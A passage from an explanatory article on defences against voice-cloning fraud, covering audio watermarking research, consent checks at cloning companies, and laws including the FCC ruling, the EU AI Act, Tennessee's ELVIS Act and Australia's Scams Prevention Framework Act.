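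Newer methods train watermarking software with codecs, so that it learns to hide marks where they survive. *CRAW* (Chernin and Fetaya, 2026) adds a code that can repair partly damaged marks, and reports better survival than earlier methods with similar sound quality. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) found that protection depends heavily on which codecs are used in training. Training with two codecs that keep good quality at low data rates gave promising protection against codecs not used in training.

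Even a durable watermark appears only in speech from companies that add one. Finding a watermark is strong evidence that software produced the voice, but its absence means little because a fraudster can choose software that doesn't add one. Phones that displayed "no watermark found" might even do harm if people took the message to mean that the voice was genuine.

Watermarks should cause few false alarms on natural voices, but they can mislead people about synthetic voices that are used honestly. Jennifer Wexton's cloned voice would carry a watermark that correctly identified it as synthetic. If a phone treated every watermarked call as fraud, it would cut her off from the people she calls.

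### Consent checks at cloning companies

A company that sells voice cloning can ask for proof that the speaker agreed. Arshad reports that Consumer Reports, the US consumer organisation, examined six products in March 2025. Four of them, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, let the researchers clone a voice from publicly available recordings once they ticked a box saying they had the right to do so. The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, had taken steps to make it harder to clone a voice without consent.

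Microsoft and Google have gone further by requiring customers who want a custom voice to supply a recording of the speaker reading a statement of consent. Software can compare this recording with the others. A recording taken from a daughter's social media wouldn't contain the statement, but a fraudster could clone her voice with a less careful service and use the clone to read it.

After the Consumer Reports test, some commercial services evidently still let customers clone a voice from public recordings. Tang and Groh made their clones with Cartesia's software from interviews and podcasts on YouTube. They had a university ethics board's approval, but no speaker had to take part. Anyone can also download capable cloning models, such as F5-TTS and Chatterbox, and no company can check how people use them.

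Consent checks are still worth having, because many fraudsters will use whatever is easiest, and the checks never cast doubt on a genuine call. But they burden some honest users. Someone who has already lost her voice can't read out a statement, so companies would need another way to confirm that old recordings are hers.

### The law

In February 2024, a few weeks after robocalls in New Hampshire used a clone of Biden's voice, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers generally need a person's consent before they make a robocall with one. Regulators and the people called can use the ruling to act against campaigns and companies they can identify. It does much less about a kidnapper in another country, whose call was already a crime.

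The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies whose systems generate synthetic audio to label it with a mark that machines can detect. Organisations that publish a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, and AI systems that talk to people must generally make clear that they are machines. The Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving companies more time to add the marks for systems already on the market. Watermarks are still fragile, so companies may find the marking requirement hard to meet.

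Other laws protect the voice itself. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, gives people a legal right over the use of their voice, including imitations, and lets them sue distributors of software made mainly to copy voices without permission. A singer can use the act against an imitator who sells records under his own name, but a family can't use it against a caller they are unable to find.

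Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act 2025 requires businesses that scams pass through to prevent, detect, report and disrupt them, with penalties of up to A$50 million for each breach, according to *BVI* (2026), a proposal for verifying who is calling. In May 2026 the government designated banks, phone companies and digital platforms under the Act, though most of their detailed obligations don't begin until 31 March 2027.

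These businesses can act without judging any voice, by delaying an unusual payment or blocking a faked number. Delays also hold up honest customers who make unusual payments, so the rules will have to balance preventing fraud against that inconvenience. *BVI* also points to a need for banks to be able to prove that their calls are genuine. Otherwise a customer who has learned to distrust voices will have no good reason to believe her own bank when it calls to warn her about a fraud.
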